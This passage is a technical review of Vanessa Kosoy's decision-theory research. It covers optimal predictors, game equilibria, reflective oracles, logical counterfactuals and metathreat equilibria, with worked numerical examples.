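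Kosoy replied that the post doesn't address this question. The number of actions stays constant as k grows, so the theorems don't cover a sequence of games with more and more actions. The difficulty is in computing the payoffs from x. Kosoy had seen some papers on Nash-like equilibria with computational limits, but thought the area largely unexplored.

For large games, Kosoy cited an algorithm by Lipton, Markakis and Mehta that finds an ε-equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than ε by switching, in time of about n^((log n)/ε²) for n actions. In some ε-equilibrium, each player chooses uniformly at random from a list of about (log n)/ε² actions, with repeats allowed, so the algorithm can try all such lists. For fixed ε, this time is quasi-polynomial in n, so it eventually grows much more slowly than exponential time. Taken literally, though, with ε = 0.1 and logarithms to base 2, the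 formula falls below 2ⁿ only when n exceeds about 20,000.

### Reflective oracles and repeated games

Fallenstein and colleagues' players follow the same loop but use a reflective oracle instead of the predictors. A player with two actions builds a program that outputs 1 with probability (u₁ − u₀ + 1)/2, where u₀ and u₁ are the payoffs of the actions given how the other players act. The player then asks the oracle whether this probability exceeds one half, and uses the answer as its action. The players' strategies form a Nash equilibrium exactly when the oracle is correct on these queries. Every Nash equilibrium of the game also arises from some reflective oracle, so the theory doesn't determine which one the players will reach.

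This equilibrium is exact and holds against every possible switch, while Kosoy's holds only on average over x, up to a vanishing error, and only against switches with limited resources. But Kosoy's players need no oracle, and their payoffs can be any function of x, even an uncomputable one. The advice may still be uncomputable. A commenter on *World-models containing self-models* thought that optimal predictors could play the role of reflective oracles for bounded agents, but called both "just analysis tools though, not algorithms".

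Neither construction explains how players come to know each other. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) studies players who have to learn about each other through repeated interaction. According to an earlier theorem, Bayesian players in an infinitely repeated game converge to an ε-equilibrium if each gives the others' actual strategies a positive prior probability, a "grain of truth". This condition is hard to meet because the best response to a class of strategies usually lies outside the class.

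The paper illustrates the problem with a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both players get 3/4 if both cooperate and 1/4 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 1 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Each strategy in one class cooperates until some set round, or until the opponent defects, and defects from then on. A Bayesian player who expects an opponent from this class will also play a strategy from the class. This no longer holds if the class also includes tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move.

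The paper's solution is the class of all strategies that a randomized program can compute using a reflective oracle. This class contains every computable strategy and the best responses of Bayesian players whose priors cover the class. The result assumes bounded rewards, finitely many actions and observations, and computable discounting of future rewards.

Bayesian players may fail if they also have to learn the rules of the environment. One wrong action can cause a permanent loss, so a player whose prior makes an action look dangerous may never try it and so never learn that it is safe. A player using *Thompson sampling* avoids this by drawing a hypothesis at random from its current beliefs and acting for a while as if it were true. If all players do this, they converge to an ε-equilibrium for every ε > 0 in any unknown computable environment.

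*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* also proves that some reflective oracle is limit computable. The proof's algorithm assigns rounded answers to the first few queries, runs the programs in those queries for a few steps, and checks the results for contradictions. It then adds queries, steps and precision, and backtracks when no consistent extension exists. Each level allows only finitely many choices, so every answer eventually settles. A computer can therefore approximate these players. Kosoy's players have explicit time budgets, but they play a single round with predictors that are already optimal, and the theorems include no learning process.

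In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs above, defecting yields exactly 1/4 more than cooperating, whatever the probability that the other player cooperates. Strict maximizers that use causal decision theory (CDT) and optimal predictors therefore almost always defect and get about 1/4 each, even if both run the same program and would get 3/4 each by cooperating. In the reply to the comment, Kosoy planned to replace CDT with a decision rule based on logical counterfactuals, which would lead to a different kind of equilibrium, the metathreat equilibrium.

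## What would happen if the agent chose differently

CDT holds the other player's move fixed, but two copies of one deterministic program must make the same move in the prisoner's dilemma. It would make more sense to compare each copy's payoff if the program outputs "cooperate" with its payoff if the program outputs "defect". But the program has only one output. If that output is "defect", someone with enough time can prove it, so supposing that the program cooperates contradicts a theorem. In ordinary logic, anything follows from a contradiction (the principle of explosion), so cooperation would imply a payoff of 3/4 and also a payoff of 0.

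This can mislead an agent that reasons by proof. Suppose such an agent can take either $5 or $10 and finds a proof that it will take the $5. It can then also prove "if I take the $10, I get nothing", which is true only because the agent won't take the $10. Since $5 is better than nothing, the agent takes the $5, as it proved it would.

A logical counterfactual is meant to give a sensible answer to the question of what would happen if the agent chose differently. Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed informally, needs one for every option, because it rates each possible output of the agent's algorithm by the expected payoff if the algorithm produced that output. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, argue that two standard formulations of decision theory cannot describe an ideal decision procedure, and name logical counterfactuals as a promising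 direction. Others doubt that decision theory needs them. *Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* criticises the whole idea, using the example of a robot that takes action X, then later simulates its own source code and finds that the code outputs X.

Kosoy uses an efficient algorithm's best estimate of what would happen if the agent chose differently, instead of what logically follows from that assumption. An algorithm without the time to find the contradiction in the assumption can still give a reasonable estimate.

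### Estimates conditional on something false

Kosoy and Appel show that optimal predictors have conditional estimates much like conditional probabilities. For two yes-or-no properties, one of which is the condition, the conditional estimate is the estimate that both hold divided by the estimate that the condition holds. If the condition is not too rare, this ratio is an optimal predictor of the other property on the questions where the condition holds.

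The questions that matter for a counterfactual are those on which the condition fails. The word ensemble here contains none of them, so two optimal predictors could still disagree on them. Kosoy and Appel's Theorem 5.4 shows that the predictors agree on these questions too when efficient algorithms cannot rule out the condition.

Let L be the set of questions on which the condition holds, and let P and P′ be two optimal predictors of the payoff given L. Let R be an optimal predictor of the condition itself, and write 1_L for the function that is 1 on L and 0 elsewhere. An efficient algorithm can compute (P − P′)², so it can serve as a test of R. Orthogonality then gives

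E[R · (P − P′)²] ≈ E[1_L · (P − P′)²].

The right-hand side is small because P and P′ nearly agree wherever the condition holds. If R never falls below some r > 0, the left-hand side is at least r · E[(P − P′)²], where the average is over all questions. So P and P′ must nearly agree even where the condition is false.

For instance, suppose the condition holds on half the questions and R is always at least 0.1. Ignoring the error terms, the mean squared disagreement over all questions is then at most five times the disagreement on L. If R can be as low as 0.001, the factor is 500.

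In the choice between $5 and $10, let the condition be that the agent takes the $10. An efficient algorithm that is allowed to assume this condition can predict a payoff of $10. The theorem then implies that any optimal conditional estimate is close to $10 on average, including on questions where the agent actually takes the $5. This holds only if the agent's choice is hard to predict. If an efficient algorithm can predict that the agent will take the $5, the theorem doesn't constrain the estimated payoff for taking the $10, so an estimate of $0 is as acceptable as one of $10.

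Kosoy had proved an earlier version of this result on the forum. The result shows that the estimate is well defined but doesn't settle whether an agent should act on it.

### Regression instead of conditioning

An agent that relies on random advice can give different outputs for the same question x, so a vector p(x) lists the probability of each action.

Kosoy introduces the problem with an ordinary probability distribution over possible worlds, each with its own action probabilities p and payoff u. For a deterministic agent, the value of action a is E[u·pₐ]/E[pₐ], the average payoff in the worlds where the agent takes a. The same formula makes sense for a random agent, but it leads to behaviour like that of evidential decision theory, which rates an action by the payoff the agent would expect if it learned it had taken that action. Suppose there is only one world, with p = (0.9, 0.1) and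 u = 0.9. The formula rates both actions at 0.9, although a single world gives no evidence about how the payoff varies with the action.

Kosoy instead fits a linear regression. The values u* of the actions are the numbers that minimize E[(u − p·u*)²], where p·u* is the average of the values weighted by the action probabilities. They solve

E[ppᵗ] u* = E[up],

where ppᵗ is the matrix of products of the action probabilities.

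In an example with two equally likely worlds, p = (0.9, 0.1) and the payoff is 0.9 in one, while p = (0.1, 0.9) and the payoff is 0.1 in the other. The weighted formula gives the first action (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1)/(0.9 + 0.1) = 0.82 and the second 0.18. For the regression, E[ppᵗ] has rows (0.41, 0.09) and (0.09, 0.41), and E[up] = (0.41, 0.09), so u* = (1, 0). The payoff equals the probability of the first action in both worlds, and the regression extends this pattern to an agent that is certain to take that action.

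The extension assumes that the payoff is linear in the probabilities. If someone rewarded the agent for being more likely than not to take the first action, the payoffs in the two worlds might be 1 and 0. The regression would then give 1.125 and −0.125, neither of which the agent could receive.

The equation may also have no unique solution. If p is always (0.5, 0.5), every entry of E[ppᵗ] is 0.25 and the matrix is singular. With an average payoff of 0.5, the values (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) all solve the equation. If the matrix is nearly singular, small errors in E[up] can change the solution greatly. For example, if the two worlds have p = (0.51, 0.49) and p = (0.49, 0.51), the lowest eigenvalue is 0.0002, and errors of 0.0001 in opposite directions in the two entries of E[up] move the two values by 0.5 each. In the first example, where the lowest eigenvalue is 0.32, the same errors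 move them by about 0.0003.

To apply this to optimal predictors, Kosoy estimates every entry of ppᵗ and up for each question x and solves the equation with the estimates. The true p(x) is a single vector, so the true ppᵗ is singular whenever there are two or more actions. The estimated matrix can be inverted only because the estimates reflect uncertainty about p(x), so an agent that could predict itself perfectly would have no counterfactuals of this kind.

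Kosoy proves that if the lowest eigenvalue of the estimated matrix stays above 1/γ, where γ may grow with the problem size, then any two of the procedure's solutions nearly agree on the value of every action, but the bound on their mean squared disagreement grows as γ⁵ times the original error. If the payoff is p·v, where an efficient algorithm can compute the values v, then under similar conditions the procedure recovers v.

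### Making the agent hard to predict

Nothing so far stops an agent from being too predictable. In 2016 Kosoy proposed making the agent's choice look random to efficient predictors, to guarantee the necessary uncertainty about what it will do.

Suppose the agent wants to take action a with probability qₐ. With real random numbers, it could go through the actions in order, draw a number between 0 and 1 for each, and take the first action whose number is at most that action's share of the remaining probability. With q = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the thresholds are 0.5, 0.6 and 1. Kosoy replaces the random numbers with a fixed function h(x) that no efficient test can distinguish from them, up to a small error. Someone who could compute h would know which numbers the agent uses on question x, but an efficient predictor can do no better than treat them as random.

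If every qₐ is at least ζ and there are n actions, the lowest eigenvalue of the estimated matrix is at least

ζⁿ / (n(n + 1)),

apart from a shortfall that is small on average. Kosoy then shows that, if h is close enough to random, one can choose an optimal predictor of the matrix that always respects this bound.

The lower bound on the eigenvalue is small. With two actions and ζ = 0.1, it is about 0.0017, so γ is 600 and γ⁵ is about 8 × 10¹³. The true eigenvalue can be much higher. If q is fixed and easy to compute, the estimated matrix is nearly diagonal with the entries of q, and its lowest eigenvalue is close to 0.1. Still, as with the game theorems, the guarantee concerns a limit and provides little assurance at realistic sizes. Another drawback is that the agent must take even its worst action with probability at least ζ. Thermalizers already do something like this, because they give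 every action some probability.

Kosoy proves that suitable functions h exist by choosing one at random. If the word ensemble is spread over enough questions, a random function passes all the efficient tests with probability one. The proof gives no algorithm for h. To use such a function, the agent would have to compute it even though its own predictors could not.

A commenter found the method very similar to earlier attempts to repair decision theory, and basically the same as "playing chicken with the universe". An agent that plays chicken looks for a proof that it will not take some action and, if it finds one, immediately takes that action. If its logic is sound, no such proof exists, so the agent can suppose that it takes any action without contradiction. The commenter thought this corresponded to randomizing at a very low temperature. Kosoy largely agreed, calling the work "more or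 less a formalisation" of the commenter's ideas, with matrices added because the estimates are random.

One advantage of Kosoy's agent over an agent that plays chicken by proof is that it takes every action on some actual questions, and its estimates can draw on those. The proof-based agent takes its unchosen actions only in strange mathematical models, where a proof exists that it won't take them and the chicken rule therefore applies. Payoffs in such models can be a poor guide to payoffs in reality.

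### Metathreat equilibria

Kosoy wanted these counterfactuals to produce superrational play. *Superrationality* is Douglas Hofstadter's idea that players who reason alike should cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, and Kosoy (2015) looks for a general version of it in *Superrationality in arbitrary games*. The players in the post can read each other's source code, and Kosoy starts from CDT agents that may rewrite themselves before the game.

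Such an agent could turn itself into a "cliquebot", which cooperates if the other program begins with the same text and defects otherwise. Two cliquebots cooperate, and neither gains by switching to another program. But two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, and so are two cliquebots that cooperate with each other only with probability p. With the payoffs used earlier, these cliquebots get 1/4 + p/2 each, while any program outside the clique gets at most 1/4 against them, so players could be stuck at almost any level of cooperation.

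To remove the bad equilibria, Kosoy first requires that an equilibrium be the limit of equilibria among thermalizers as their temperatures fall to zero. Kosoy believes this requirement rules out a pair of programs that always defect, because other programs do equally well against a defector and better against everyone else. It does not rule out the half-hearted cliquebots, each of which in effect threatens to punish anyone who deviates, anyone who fails to make that threat, and so on without end.

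The *metathreat hierarchy* cuts the tower off at a finite level. At level 0, players choose actions in the original game. At level 1, each chooses a rule that responds to the others' actions, possibly using m coin tosses. Each rule must have at least one response that remains possible whatever the others do. This ensures that the players' rules together produce exactly one distribution of actions, which determines the payoffs. Two players who simply copied each other would violate this condition, and any probability of cooperation would be consistent with their rules. At level 2, players choose rules that respond to level 1 rules, and so on. A *metathreat equilibrium* is the resulting play of the original game in the limit of zero temperature and many coin tosses.

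For the prisoner's dilemma, Kosoy believes that the only level 1 equilibrium is mutual cooperation. The players answer cooperation with cooperation, and answer defection with cooperation only with probability 2⁻ᵐ. If c₁ and c₂ are the two players' probabilities of cooperating, these rules give

1 − c₁ = (1 − c₂)(1 − 2⁻ᵐ),

and the same with the players exchanged, so both must cooperate with certainty. With m = 10 and the payoffs above, a player who switched to always defecting would get about 0.251 instead of 0.75. A player who answered cooperation with cooperation only 90% of the time, and defection always with defection, would bring both players' cooperation down to about 1%.

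The result depends on the size of the payoffs as well as their order. In the comments, Kosoy notes that these rules stop being an equilibrium if the payoff for mutual cooperation is lower than the average of the payoffs for defecting alone and cooperating alone. Both players would then prefer to cooperate less often.

Kosoy calls the post an informal summary that needs more work, and states the prisoner's dilemma result without proof. The post leaves open whether the equilibria settle down at higher levels and whether they are always efficient, meaning that no other outcome would be better for one player and no worse for the rest.

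The post also sketches how logical counterfactuals could lead to level 1 equilibria. The agent would first estimate its payoff conditional on adopting each possible rule, and choose a rule by pseudorandom coin tosses. It would then predict the opponent's move, with enough computing time to be certain of the opponent's first-stage choice, and respond according to its own rule. Kosoy called this "not entirely natural", because the procedure requires specifying which parts of the world are opponents' actions. In a comment on *Logical Counterfactuals Consistent Under Self-Modification* (abramdemski, 2015), Kosoy suggested a more general reading, in which a metathreat is a policy that assigns an action to each possible "logical universe".

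The regression and pseudorandomization results supply parts of this plan. In 2016, when Kosoy replied to the comment about playing chicken, having the agent choose such a policy was still a future step. Kosoy does not appear to have published the full derivation since.

### Counterfactuals from logical induction and reflective oracles

In 2018, *Logical counterfactuals and differential privacy* tried to build counterfactuals from the prices of logical induction. Its test case is a variant of Newcomb's problem in which an agent may take one box or two. The agent receives $1,000,000 times the probability that yesterday's market gave to its taking one box, plus $1,000 if it takes both.

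An agent that always takes one box gets about $1,000,000, because the market learns to predict that choice. But today's agent already knows yesterday's price. If that price is near 1, the agent estimates that it would get about $1,000,000 from one box and $1,001,000 from two, so it takes both. The market would have predicted this, so the price can't have been near 1.

One remedy is to take the estimates from an earlier day k, when the market doesn't yet know what price it will reach. These estimates link taking one box with a high price. But they also leave out anything useful the market has learned since, such as whether today's problem includes a bonus for taking both boxes. The proposal therefore combines the two days:

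Pₙ(φ | ψ) = Σ_y P_k(φ | ψ and Y = y) · Pₙ(Y = y).

Here ψ is the supposed action, φ is the outcome, and Y stands for facts that carry no information about the action, according to the market on day k. The early prices supply the connection between action and outcome, and today's prices the facts. When useful facts carry information about the action, the post's method adds random noise to remove that information while keeping as much of the rest as possible. Differential privacy similarly uses noise to publish statistics without exposing individuals.

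The post sketched a proof that such an agent does about as well as the best agent that always takes the same action. Its author later marked it as having "major flaws". In a comment on *Logical counterfactuals and differential privacy*, the author wrote that the theorem and examples work only with a different measure of how much information to preserve. The result also depends heavily on which facts the designer picks, and a rich collection of facts is not enough.

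The author's replacement uses reflective oracles and addresses a more basic ambiguity. Suppose someone guesses heads, the coin lands tails, and we ask what would have happened if they had guessed tails. If we hold the coin fixed, the guess would have been right. If we instead hold fixed that the guess and the coin differ, the coin would have landed heads. The second answer is absurd, but a joint probability distribution over guesses and coin flips gives no reason to prefer the first.

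In the new model, the agent's observation encodes both a hidden state and whether the environment will force it to explore by taking a random action. The agent doesn't know the encoding, so it considers every way of matching up observations that might share a hidden state. Each matching determines what to hold fixed when the action varies. The agent then adopts the matching with the highest expected payoff, as calculated before any observation.

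Kosoy proves that this agent achieves the highest expected payoff available, given that exploration overrides its choice with a small probability ε. When the agent isn't exploring, its payoff estimate for the action it takes is accurate to within 4√ε times the maximum payoff, with probability at least 1 − √ε. For example, with ε = 0.0001, the error is below 4% of the maximum at least 99% of the time.

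These guarantees don't cover environments that punish exploration itself, and Kosoy expected the agent to fail if someone extended the model to include them. The agent also refuses to pay in *counterfactual mugging*, where a reliable predictor tosses a coin. If it lands one way, the predictor asks the agent for money. If it lands the other way, the predictor gives the agent a larger sum, but only if the agent would have paid when asked. Agreeing in advance to pay is worthwhile on average, so Kosoy counted the refusal as a failure. She had not yet managed to formulate the symmetric prisoner's dilemma in this setting and did not know how the agent would play it.
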